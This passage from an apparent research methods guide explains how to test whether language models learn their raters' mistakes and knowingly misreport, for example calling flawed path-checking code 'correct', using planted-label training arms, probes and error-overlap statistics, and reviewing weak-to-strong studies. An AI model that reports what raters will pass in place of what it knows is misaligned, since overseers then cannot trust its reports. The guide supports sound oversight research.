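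But a new context can give the model the answer or change its belief. Cooney and colleagues warn against starting the model's reply with part of the answer, and against retraining it to confess using data that could teach it the fact again. They recommend checking that a belief persists across several contexts. Giving the model a role creates a similar problem. In tests by von Klinski and colleagues, models contradicted well-known facts when told to play a conspiracy theorist. If a model reports the path flaw only when told to play a security expert, it has access to the relevant information, but it may not have considered the flaw when it gave its ordinary report.

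Repeated sampling means asking the trained model the same question many times and looking for the true answer among its replies. It can miss knowledge the model has. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled three small models 1,000 times on each of about 1,700 factual questions. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the true answer, yet a probe ranked that answer above every wrong one.

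Repeated sampling can also make a model seem to know about a flaw when it doesn't. If the engineers pass 80% of functions with the path flaw, a model that has learned only their labelling frequencies will call such functions "incorrect" 20% of the time. A few true answers among many samples are therefore weak evidence that the model knows about the flaw, if the question is a yes/no one that appeared in training. Asking for an input that exposes the flaw is a better test, because a model is unlikely to produce one by chance.

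A probe could serve as a knowledge check too, but it may track something other than the truth. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight existing probes on items where the true answer was, for instance, the less likely one or the one that broke a formatting instruction. Every probe failed at least one of these tests. The information a probe detects in the activations may also have no effect on the model's answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) put a wrong intermediate result into arithmetic problems and trained probes to detect it. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.98, but were close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong.

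All of these checks share a limitation that Cooney and colleagues describe as circular. Showing that a model secretly knows the true answer is itself a form of lie detection, so a test set that relies on it contains only misreports that some method can expose. They confirmed their own models' beliefs by looking at the models' written reasoning, which partly explains why a detector that reads this reasoning did much better than the others. An experimenter should use at least two different checks and report results for the items that pass each one. Items that fail should stay in the data as false reports, since the model may still know the true answer.

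### Train three copies of the model

The experimenter then trains three copies of the same untuned model on the same functions in the same order, changing only the labels. Suppose there are 10,000 functions, half of them flawed, and 500 of the flawed ones have the path flaw.

| Training arm | Path-flaw functions labelled "correct" | Other flawed functions labelled "correct" | What the arm helps to rule out |
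|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0 of 500 | 0 of 4,500 | That the functions are simply too hard, or that any training on this task causes the false reports |
| Planted errors in one kind | 500 of 500 | 0 of 4,500 | Nothing alone; the other two arms are comparisons for it |
| Planted errors scattered at random | About 50 of 500 | About 450 of 4,500 | That 500 wrong labels do the same harm wherever they fall |

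Ignorance and shared difficulty are poor explanations if false reports on new path-flaw functions are common only in the arm with concentrated errors. The number of wrong labels can't explain the result either, because the scattered arm has just as many. Only about 10% of path-flaw functions in the scattered arm have a wrong label, well below the one-half threshold, so the model's best guess there should stay true.

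The scattered errors fall only on flawed functions, so that both arms with errors teach the model to say "correct" equally often. If they were spread over all 10,000 functions, about half would be sound code labeled flawed. The share of "correct" labels would then be about 50% in the scattered arm and 55% in the concentrated one, and a general habit of approving code could explain part of the difference between the arms.

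The clean arm has a less obvious problem. Its 500 truthful labels may teach the model to recognise a bug it would otherwise have missed. The gap between the arms then combines the harm from wrong labels with the benefit from right ones. To separate the two, the experimenter can train another copy on data with no path-flaw functions and compare it with the concentrated arm.

None of the arms rules out answering to pass, because they vary the labels and not what the rater can catch.

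### Add controls and remove accidental cues

Each path-flaw function in the test needs a matched control, a function of similar topic and difficulty but of a kind that is labeled truthfully in every arm's training data. A good control is a function that checks paths but doesn't handle ".." (the parent directory). If false reports rise equally on these controls, the model has learned something broader than the planted mistake, perhaps that path-checking code is fine.

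The controls should have the same gold label as the blind-spot items, because Burrell and Schoenebeck found that accuracy can depend heavily on which answer is true. Difficulty should be measured, for example by how often the untuned model judged such functions correctly. Length is a poor substitute, since Chew and colleagues learned little about human mistakes from such features.

Some path-flaw functions must stay out of training so that the test measures what the model learned about that kind of flaw rather than which labels it memorised. This precaution can fail if the training data contains near-copies of the held-out functions. Goel and colleagues made clean and corrupted versions of 500 arithmetic problems, so they ran an additional test that kept all versions of a problem on the same side of the train-test split. They also trained probes on four types of error and tested them on a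 fifth, to see whether the probes had learned more than what particular errors look like.

Accidental cues are the most common way to spoil such a dataset. If a language model writes the flawed functions while the sound ones come from real projects, the flawed ones may be shorter or have tidier comments. The model being tested can then learn to approve tidy comments without learning anything about paths. Even Goel and colleagues' matched problems had differences in digits, units and length that correlated with the label. In von Klinski and colleagues' first dataset, the conversation's opening instruction perfectly predicted whether the answer was true. When they placed true and false answers after the same instruction, many of the probes failed.

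To look for such cues, the experimenter can train a simple classifier to distinguish the path-flaw functions from their controls by length, word counts and formatting. If it does better than chance, the functions need rewriting. The test should also include path-flaw functions in an unfamiliar style, which a model will still respond to if it learned the flaw but not if it learned the style.

The opposite fault is a blind spot that the model can't recognise. If the untuned model can't learn to separate path-flaw functions from their controls even with truthful labels, it can't distinguish the planted errors from random ones. In that case, finding no concentration of false reports doesn't show whether models copy their raters.

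## Measure whether the model's errors coincide with the rater's

Once every item has a gold label, a rater's label and a report from the model, the experimenter can count how many items the rater and the model both get wrong. Suppose engineers and a model each judge the same 1,000 functions "correct" or "incorrect", and half of the functions are hard to judge. The engineers misjudge 20 easy functions and 180 hard ones, and the model misjudges the same number of each. The engineers and the model are both wrong on 66 functions.

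| | Model wrong | Model right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater wrong | 66 | 134 | 200 |
| Rater right | 134 | 666 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The model is wrong on 20% of all functions. If its errors were unrelated to the engineers', it would be wrong on 20%, or 40, of the 200 functions they got wrong. The same excess appears in the *conditional error rates*. The model is wrong on 33% of the functions the engineers got wrong and about 17% of those they got right.

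These rates depend on whose errors we start from. Suppose the model made only 50 errors, all on functions the engineers got wrong. The model would be wrong on 25% of the engineers' errors, but the engineers would be wrong on 100% of the model's. In *SIMIT*, Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026) started from the model's errors to study models that generate their own training labels. With methods that reward a model for matching its own majority answer or for scoring well by its own judgement, the labels were wrong 22 to 79 percentage points more often on questions the model got wrong than on those it got right. These errors coincide because the model produced the labels, so overlap alone doesn't show whether the model's errors came from the labels or the labels' errors came from the model.

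The *odds ratio* is the same in both directions. The odds that the model is wrong are 66 to 134 where the engineers are wrong and 134 to 666 where they are right. Dividing the first by the second gives (66 × 666)/(134 × 134), or about 2.4, where 1 would mean no association. The odds ratio also stays the same, on average, if the experimenter adds more of the same sort of items that the rater got wrong. This is useful because such items are often scarce.

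*Cohen's kappa* compares how often the two agree with how often they would agree by chance. Here they agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. With *p*ₒ for the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ for the expected share,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ).

In the example, *p*ₒ is 0.732 and *p*ₑ is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is about 0.16. A kappa of 0 means no association, and 1 means the model and the rater err on exactly the same items. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced this use of kappa, under the name error consistency, to compare image classifiers with people.

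Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that if two parties are equally accurate, and one copies the other with a certain probability and otherwise answers independently, kappa equals that probability. When their accuracies differ, kappa cannot reach 1. For example, a model whose 50 errors all fall among the engineers' 200 gets a kappa of only 0.35. This limit matters because strong models usually make fewer mistakes than their raters. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing items so that the reference (here, the rater) is right on half of them, because kappa then equals the copying rate whatever the model's accuracy.

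### Separate shared difficulty from copying

The 66 shared errors seem to suggest that the model learned from the engineers only when we pool easy and hard functions. The table also includes a case with the same error totals but 150 shared errors.

| Case | Functions | Both wrong | Only rater wrong | Only model wrong | Both right | Both wrong by chance | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
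| First | Easy | 1 | 19 | 19 | 461 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| First | Hard | 65 | 115 | 115 | 205 | 64.8 | 1.0 |
| First | All | 66 | 134 | 134 | 666 | 40 | 2.4 |
| Second | Easy | 10 | 10 | 10 | 470 | 0.8 | 47 |
| Second | Hard | 140 | 40 | 40 | 280 | 64.8 | 24.5 |
| Second | All | 150 | 50 | 50 | 750 | 40 | 45 |

In the first case, we would expect 64.8 shared errors by chance among the hard functions, and there are 65, so shared difficulty explains the whole association. The kappa of 0.16 is not a copying rate, because these figures can be explained without any copying. In the second case, kappa is about 0.69 and the association is strong among both the easy and the hard functions, so the split between easy and hard can't explain it.

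We can calculate how much overlap difficulty produces. Let θ be the probability that the rater gets an item wrong, and suppose the model has the same probability and their errors on any given item are independent. The expected share of items that both get wrong is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ. In the example, θ is 0.04 on easy functions and 0.36 on hard ones, so the share is 0.2² + 0.16² = 0.0656, or about 66 functions in 1,000. If the rater and model find different items hard, the covariance of their error probabilities replaces the variance.

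Software engineers ran into this problem when they hoped that separately written programs would rarely fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts how Eckhardt and Lee showed in theory that one can't assume the programs fail independently, and how Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in a 1986 experiment. Among the 24 versions that failed at least once, simultaneous failures were significantly more common than they would have been if the failures were independent.

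The experimenter can pool the groups with the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, which summarises the association at equal difficulty in one number. For each group, the count of "both wrong" is multiplied by the count of "both right" and divided by the size of the group. The odds ratio is the sum of these values divided by the corresponding sum for the two "only one wrong" counts. It is about 1.0 in the first case and 26 in the second.

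Like difficulty, the true answer can create a misleading association between the model's errors and the engineers'. Suppose 500 of the functions are flawed, and the engineers and the model err only by passing flawed code. If each independently passes 200 of the 500, they will share about 80 errors, compared with the 40 expected if their errors were independent across all the functions. The odds ratio will be 3.8 over all functions but 1 among the flawed ones. This is another reason to compare only items with the same gold label.

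In practice, the experimenter first has to measure difficulty. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) scores each question by the share of other models that answer it correctly, leaving out the model under test. Because it uses only four models, the score has just four possible values. Adjusting for a score this coarse removes only part of the effect of difficulty. If a score put one function in five in the wrong half, the pooled odds ratio in the first case would fall only from 2.4 to about 1.8, and the remaining association might be mistaken for copying.

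Adjusting for a difficulty score can also hide the effect the experimenter is looking for. If the other models learned from the same engineers, they will also fail on functions in the engineers' blind spots, and the score will class those functions as hard. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), a study of models answering in several languages, had a related problem because its difficulty measure was partly based on the answers being compared, so it treats its adjusted estimate as a lower bound. A safer score comes from models that were not trained on the rater's labels, such as the clean-label copy in the three-arm design.

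When a gold label is wrong, a correct answer given by both the model and the rater counts as a shared error. This inflates the odds ratio most among easy items. If 3% of the gold labels in the first case were wrong, the odds ratio would hardly change among hard functions but would rise from 1.3 to about 18 among easy ones. A model that had learned the rater's mistakes would also show a strong association on easy items, so the recheck of gold labels should start with the shared errors there.

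### Compare the wrong answers themselves

When questions have more than two options, the experimenter can also measure how often the rater and model choose the *same* wrong answer when both are wrong. On a four-option question, they would match a third of the time if each picked at random from the three wrong options.

Language models match one another far more often than that. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average. For 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42%, against about 13% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

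Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended kappa to take account of which wrong answer each model favours. Their measure, CAPA, uses the probability each model gives to every option. For each question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products, which gives the chance that the models would answer alike. The average over all questions replaces *p*ₒ in the formula for kappa. The expected agreement is

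*p*ₑ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*K* − 1),

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the right option and *K* is the number of options. A human rater gives only one label, but the experimenter can treat it as having probability 1. For yes/no questions with definite answers, CAPA is the same as kappa. It assumes that chance errors spread evenly over the wrong options, so a tempting option still counts as similarity.

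A *shuffled baseline* drops that assumption by using the models' actual answers. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 1,500 four-option questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option in 64% to 74% of cases. Shuffling the answers across questions lowered the rate to 26% to 27%. Shuffling preserves any general preference for one letter, so such a preference can't explain the gap.

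The shuffled rate is close to one in four, probably because wrong answers to different questions can match on any of four letters. Wrong answers to the same question can match on only three, so a third may be a fairer baseline. The shuffle also removes everything specific to a question, including a tempting option or a wrong gold label, so the gap shows that the models err alike on particular questions but not why. On 134 questions, every answer the program could read was the same option, which differed from the gold label. Degtiarev and colleagues consider these candidates for human review, because the models might share a mistake or the gold label might be wrong.

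*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) sets a stricter baseline. For each pair among 38 models, it uses the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide, so the baseline already accounts for popular wrong options. Agreement beyond that baseline averaged about 0.14 on a scale like kappa's. Part of this could still arise because the same questions are hard for both models, since the baseline assumes that two models err on the same question only by chance.

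The equivalent baseline for a rater is how often models that never saw the rater's labels give the rater's wrong answer to the same item. Suppose the engineers wrongly blame symbolic links for 50 failures. The trained model does the same for 40 of them, and a copy trained without the engineers' labels does so for 35. Only the difference of five suggests that the model learned from the engineers.

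A baseline should also allow for grading habits such as harshness. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied Jev, a classifier that grades texts against set criteria. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, three language models repeated its wrong grade 96.0% of the time. As a baseline, the same models gave that grade 50.3% of the time to other texts with the same criterion and human label, so their grading habits account for about half of the repeats. However, Jev's grades were counted as errors because they differed from human grades, and among the texts that several people had graded, the graders disagreed with each other on most.

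### Uncertainty and selection

The precision of an overlap estimate depends on the smallest count in the table, which is often the number of shared errors. In the first case, the easy functions have only one shared error, so the 95% confidence interval for their odds ratio runs from about 0.2 to 10, which is compatible with a strong association in either direction. For all 1,000 functions the interval is 1.7 to 3.5, which excludes 1 even though difficulty explains the association. A confidence interval accounts for chance in which functions were sampled, but not for a misleading comparison, such as one that pools easy and hard functions.

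To estimate the uncertainty in kappa, Klein and colleagues recommend the *bootstrap*. The experimenter draws 1,000 items at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, recalculates kappa, and does this many times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. In their simulations, this interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. With few items and accuracies near 0% or 100%, kappa also tended to be too low. When they applied the method to published comparisons of image models with people, many of the reported differences between models were not statistically significant.

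Similar items add less information than the same number of independent items. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with 400 texts, a score of 90% and a correlation of 0.1 between texts from the same source. The margin of error is 4.3 percentage points with ten texts per source and 9.3 with fifty. If the experimenter made many flawed functions from each of a few templates, the bootstrap should resample whole templates rather than individual functions. Adding templates reduces the margin of error more than adding functions to existing templates.

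Asking the model the same question repeatedly doesn't create new items either. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected about 350 answers from each of 15 models to each of 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. For the median model, about 91% of the variance in error was between questions rather than between answers to the same question. Repeats can show how stable a model's error on a question is, but they provide little evidence about whether it errs on other questions.

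Selection is a further problem. To study misreports, the experimenter wants to keep only the items on which the model passes a knowledge check. Let *s* be the share of items in each cell of the table that pass. Filtering multiplies the odds ratio by

(*s* for both wrong × *s* for both right)/(*s* for only rater wrong × *s* for only model wrong).

The filter is harmless only if this factor is close to 1. Suppose that in the second case 30% of the items that both the rater and the model got wrong pass the check, perhaps because training damaged the model's knowledge in the blind spot. Suppose also that 95% pass where both are right, 90% where only the rater is wrong, and 60% where only the model is wrong. The factor is then 0.53, and the odds ratio falls from 45 to about 24.

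The bias can also go the other way. An experimenter who knows the blind spot may write specific questions about it, such as whether a path into "/safedir-old" opens a file, and vaguer ones about everything else. If this raises the pass rate for shared errors to 95%, the odds ratio in the first case rises from 2.4 to about 4.1. The checks for the matched controls therefore need to be just as specific, and the experimenter should report the pass rate in all four cells.

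Adjusting for difficulty is still necessary after filtering for items the untuned model answers correctly. A hard item can pass the filter by luck, and both the rater and the model are more likely to err on such an item than on an easy one.

### How much overlap to expect without the rater

Even if the association remains after all these adjustments, it may have existed before the model was trained on the rater's labels, so the experimenter needs to know how much the errors would overlap without that training.

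This starting overlap is large, and it grows with ability. Goel, Strüber and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy on two sets of difficult questions. They used CAPA to compare each model with models from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty probably isn't the main cause of the trend. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even after allowing for shared developers and designs.

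Fortuna and Bertalanič found that their 15 models all tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After they removed this tendency, the errors of different models on the same question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers in the key changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%, so wrong answers in the key were not the main cause. Similar training text and features of the questions remain possible causes, and the correlations don't show which is responsible.

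If the rater is a smaller language model, its errors normally overlap strongly with those of the model under test. Differences in design reduce this overlap but may not eliminate it. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), the older text classifier RoBERTa shared fewer errors with newer language models than they shared with one another, but still more than twice as many as expected by chance.

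Before any training on human raters' labels, a model's errors probably overlap less with the raters' errors than with other models'. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people and four AI models at detecting synthetic legal evidence, using 999 images. The models' correctness correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 with one another's, but people's correlated at only 0.26 to 0.34 with any one model's. This correlation equals kappa when the two accuracies are equal, so a model could have a kappa of 0.3 with its human raters without training on their labels, although the figure will vary with the task. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) also found moderate correlations between the probabilities language models gave to wrong options and how often students chose them.

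A model may also gain less from a rater's labels if its errors already overlapped with the rater's before training. Goel, Strüber and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger model improved less when its mistakes already resembled the smaller one's, with a correlation of −0.35 after adjusting for the gap in accuracy. A test therefore needs to compare the model's agreement with the rater before and after training.

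In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) studied *named entity recognition*, the task of marking names of people, places and other things in text. They had large language models label training text and trained smaller models on the labels. They also had the large models label the test text, and checked how many of a smaller model's errors fell where the large model that labelled its training text had erred too.

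| Smaller model's error | Share at places where the labelling model also erred |
|---|---|
| Missed a name | 78.9% |
| Marked only part of a name, or too much | 81.1% |
| Gave a name the wrong type | 55.1% |
| Marked a name that was not there | 63.4% |

Merdjanovska and colleagues conclude that the smaller model largely inherited the first two kinds of error. Their overall scores suggest that the labels did harm. On one dataset, the smaller model scored 65.5 out of 100 after training on the language model's labels and 82.0 after training on clean ones. But they do not report where the clean-trained model's errors fell, so some of the overlap in the table could come from names that are hard for both models. The shares also leave out any inherited errors at places where the labelling model was right. Checking the clean-trained model at the same places would show how many of these errors occur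 without the faulty labels.

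## Train on deliberately wrong labels and compare error patterns

An experimenter can compare any two patterns of planted errors by training copies of one model on label sets with the same number of errors in different places. For example, both sets could cover the same 10,000 functions, with wrong labels on the 2,000 longest functions in one set and on 2,000 random functions in the other. If only the first copy then misjudges long functions it has never seen, the placement of the errors is responsible, because the code and the number of errors are the same in both sets.

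### Strong models trained on weaker models' labels

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) reports the founding experiment of this kind. It tested what happens when a model learns from raters less capable than itself, using a small language model in place of human raters. The researchers trained the small model on half of a dataset with gold labels, then had it label the other half. They trained a larger model, the *student*, on those labels, and another copy of the larger model on gold labels to show the best it could do. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest.

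The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) measures how far the student gets from the rater's accuracy towards that ceiling:

PGR = (student − rater)/(ceiling − rater).

If the rater is right on 70% of items, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 77%, the PGR is 35%. A student that copied the rater perfectly would score 0%.

On 22 yes/no language tasks, the students nearly always beat their raters, and the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest raters but could recover more than 40% when student and rater were close in size. The students did worst at predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, usually recovering about 10% of the gap.

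A student that beats its rater has rejected some of the rater's errors. To see how many it shared, Burns and colleagues measured how often the student and rater agreed, and split the result by whether the rater was right. Suppose the rater gets 700 of 1,000 yes/no items right, and the student agrees with the rater on 650 of these and on 180 of the 300 the rater gets wrong. They agree on 830 items, or 83%. A student that shared none of the errors could agree on at most 700, so agreement above the rater's accuracy proves that some errors are shared. The student's own accuracy is 77%, because it is right on the 650 items and on the 120 where it rejected the rater's error. Its accuracy would exceed the agreement rate only if it rejected more than half of the rater's errors.

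With ordinary training, the students' agreement with the rater was often noticeably higher than the rater's accuracy on all three kinds of task. Larger students shared fewer of the rater's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them.

Some shared errors will be on items that both models find hard. Changes in accuracy during training are better evidence of copying, because the items don't get harder while the student trains. When the student was much larger than the rater, its accuracy against the gold labels often rose and then fell, well before it had seen all the training data once. These students learned something close to the truth before they began to reproduce the rater's errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked, which requires gold labels, would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks.

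The student models probably still had many of the true answers. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained with gold labels on the untuned model reached 72% accuracy on average, and fine-tuning the whole model on gold labels reached 82%. When Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the rater's faulty labels, a probe then trained with gold labels reached 78%, clearly better than the answers of a student trained only on the faulty labels. Training on the faulty labels had made the true answers easier to read from the activations. But because the probe learned from gold labels, the result doesn't show that the student had reached the true answer when it gave a false one.

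To keep students from drifting towards the errors, the researchers added an *auxiliary confidence loss*. In ordinary training, the student's target on each item is *f*ᵣ, the probability that the rater gives to "yes". The changed target is

(1 − α)*f*ᵣ + α*ŝ*,

where *ŝ* is the student's own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so the rater's labels dominate at the start. Later, if the rater is certain of "yes" and the student leans towards "no", the target is 0.25 and the student can keep its answer.

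With the smallest rater and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mostly because the student copied fewer errors. In a handful of cases, the student's agreement with the rater fell below the student's accuracy, which means it had rejected more than half of the rater's errors. But the method strengthens the student's answer whether it is right or wrong. Small students did slightly worse with it, and it would be little help with a student that started out by predicting its rater.

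### Equal numbers of errors in different patterns

Small language models make only one kind of error, so in an appendix Burns and colleagues built artificial raters to test how much the kind of error matters.

The researchers began with a case in which the student could copy the rater exactly. They recorded a mid-sized model's activations on a set of science questions and trained simple classifiers on the first *k* numbers of each record. A classifier that uses more of these numbers can reproduce one that uses fewer by ignoring the extra ones. The rater learned from 10,000 questions and labelled another 13,000 for the student. The student hardly improved on the rater, and the two agreed on far more questions than the rater got right. Agreement still fell short of 100%, which the researchers attributed to limited data and a mild penalty on complex solutions.

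They then replaced the rater's errors with the same number of random ones, and the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. They also tested a mixture by adding random errors to the labels of a rater that used 300 of the numbers. The student's accuracy ended up near that rater's original accuracy because the student averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

For the language tasks, the team made six label sets with the same error rate as the small model.

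| Label set | Which labels are wrong | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | Those the small model got wrong | Natural errors, many of them probably on hard items |
| Random | A random selection | Errors with no pattern to copy |
| Longest | Those of the longest items | An obvious pattern that has little to do with the question |
| Shortest | Those of the shortest items | Whether it matters which end of the length scale has the errors |
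| Strong model unsure | Those on which the large model trained on gold labels was least confident | Errors where the student probably lacks the answer |
| Strong model sure | Those on which that model was most confidently right | Errors where the student could easily have the answer |

The PGR varied widely between the six sets of labels, although each had the same number of errors. Students trained on the small model's labels often improved for a while and then learned its errors. They learned the errors much faster when these were on the longest items, and often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random. The items were the same in each case, so difficulty can't explain these differences.

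The length-based sets are especially useful for studying misreports because every label on a long item is the opposite of the truth, whether the truth is yes or no. A student can reproduce this on new items only if it detects the length, works out the true answer and reverses it. A score far below 50% on new long items would be strong evidence that the student had worked out the true answers and misreported them. Labelling every function that has the path flaw as "correct" gives no such evidence, because the student can learn that label without recognising the code as flawed.

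Finally, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding the rater's opinion to each prompt, as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The students' answers almost exactly matched these opinions. The average PGR was 0.002 with ordinary training and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The confidence loss helped on several tasks, but its average PGR had an uncertainty of 0.108, so it could be zero.

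### Why the students did not become simulators

Most of Burns and colleagues' students stopped well short of becoming the evaluation simulators that Friedl and colleagues' theorem predicts, and the larger ones copied less. This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns agents that earn the highest possible reward, because real training ends earlier. Burns and colleagues expected ordinary training on unlimited data to produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Their students went through the data only once on the preference task, twice on the language tasks and five times on chess.

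A student trained on limited data may not learn all of the engineers' errors. Suppose the engineers mislabel 1,000 of 10,000 functions because they always pass certain flaws. The path flaw accounts for 500 of these functions, and 100 rarer flaws account for five each. If the student needs about 50 examples to learn an exception to what it already knows about code, it will learn to pass the path flaw but will still report the rarer ones. With ten times as many functions from the same engineers, it would see 50 examples of each rare flaw and could copy all the errors, although the share of wrong labels would still be 10%.

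*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly advises against training the stronger model for too long, arguing on theoretical grounds that it will overfit to the weaker model's labels.

A student may also be unable to represent some of the rater's errors, and then more data won't teach them. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed tasks where the answer is a number. They measured the distance between two sets of answers by the average squared difference and proved that

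distance(student, truth) ≤ distance(rater, truth) − distance(student, rater).

The student's error is lower than the rater's by at least the amount the two still differ after training. For example, if the rater's error is 0.20 and the student differs from the rater by 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12. The proof treats the student's answers as the closest point to the rater's labels within the set of answers the student can learn, and applies a version of Pythagoras's theorem. This requires the set to contain the truth and be convex, meaning that any average of two learnable solutions is also learnable. Training only a linear final layer on fixed activations gives a convex set, but fine-tuning a whole network generally doesn't.

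If the student can represent all of the rater's errors, the last term can shrink to zero and the guarantee disappears. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example with two groups of raters that have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other, depending on whether the student can represent the raters' largest errors. An experimenter therefore can't predict from a rater's accuracy alone how much error the student will inherit.

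Limits of this second kind should weaken as models grow, so they don't easily explain why larger students copied less. Burns and colleagues suggest instead that pretrained models may struggle to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when data is limited. A larger student also starts out better at the task, so the true answer may be easier for it to learn than the rater's errors.

They warn that this may not carry over to human raters. Language models learn from so much human writing that a future model will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes. The students in their experiments had never trained to predict small language models. Copying a human rater may therefore be much easier than copying a small model, and closer to the case in which the prompt contained the rater's opinion. If so, their main results may be too optimistic.

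They also worry that the students had already seen many of the tasks in some form during pretraining, which would make the true answers easier to draw out. As a partial check, they used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to label training images for a newer network that had previously learned only from unlabeled images. The newer network reached 64.2% accuracy with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with gold labels. So a student can be more accurate than its rater without having seen the task before, although AlexNet's errors are a poor model of human errors.

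### A consistent rule against random errors

Burns and colleagues' student models had already learned a good deal about their tasks in pretraining. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) removed that advantage by training networks from scratch on mathematical problems. In the main experiment, each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one condition, the wrong solutions had random errors. In the other, they had what Krestnikov calls coherent errors, meaning that they all followed one false rule for each type of problem.

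The result depends heavily on how one measures a preference for the truth. The usual measure, *pair accuracy*, is the share of problems on which the model considers the correct solution more likely than one particular wrong solution. Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong answers, and the model has learned only that half of all solutions are right. It gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The correct answer wins every comparison, even though the model has no preference for the truth as a whole. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that his error generator could produce:

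share = P(correct)/(P(correct) + sum of P(wrong)).

A model that merely reproduces the frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many wrong answers there are.

In the largest networks of the main experiment (86 million parameters), pair accuracy under random errors was 87.4%, but the share was only 59.0%. Under the false rules, the share was 48.8%, or 49.3% when he compared only solutions of equal length. So correct solutions had some advantage over random errors but none over consistent ones.

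Another of his experiments shows that pair accuracy can mislead. When he replaced one false rule with two, chosen at random for each problem, pair accuracy rose from 47% to 79% while the share stayed at about 48%. The first version of the paper presented this increase as its main evidence, and the revision withdraws it. In any test with open-ended questions, if one arm has a single planted wrong answer and the other has random ones, the random arm will look more truthful in pairwise comparisons simply because its errors are split among several wrong answers. Yes/no labels avoid the problem because each question has only one wrong answer.

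The share is also an imperfect measure, because small networks give some probability to solutions that never occur in training, which lowers it. After training without any false rule, an 86-million-parameter network scored 99.7% on one set of problems, but a 3.5-million-parameter network scored 64.1%. The low shares Krestnikov measured in his smallest networks are therefore poor evidence about which solutions they favor.

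He also tested whether it matters that the model can predict the error. In networks with 418 million to 3.1 billion parameters, he scored the correct answer against the same family of about 17 wrong answers and varied how the training data picked one of them. When the choice was random, the correct answer's share was 54% to 57%. When it depended on a single visible digit in the problem, the share fell to 43% to 45%. The correct answer was still more likely than the wrong answer the digit selected, with 65% of their combined probability in the networks where he reports this. The low overall share may therefore reflect greater uncertainty about the arithmetic rather than a preference for the false rule.

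Consistent errors also persisted in ordinary text. Krestnikov altered copies of Wikipedia paragraphs so that, for instance, "Japan" always replaced "France", and trained networks on equal amounts of original and altered text. The networks preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of pairs. The one exception to the general result was a false rule that spoiled only the first multiplication in a problem. In that case the networks favored the correct answer, with a share of 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

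### When random errors do more harm

Random errors are not always the milder kind. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label its own training data. Their method begins with a few randomly labelled items, typically eight, and goes on to add or revise labels one at a time, favouring changes that raise the score

*U* = α*P* − *I*.

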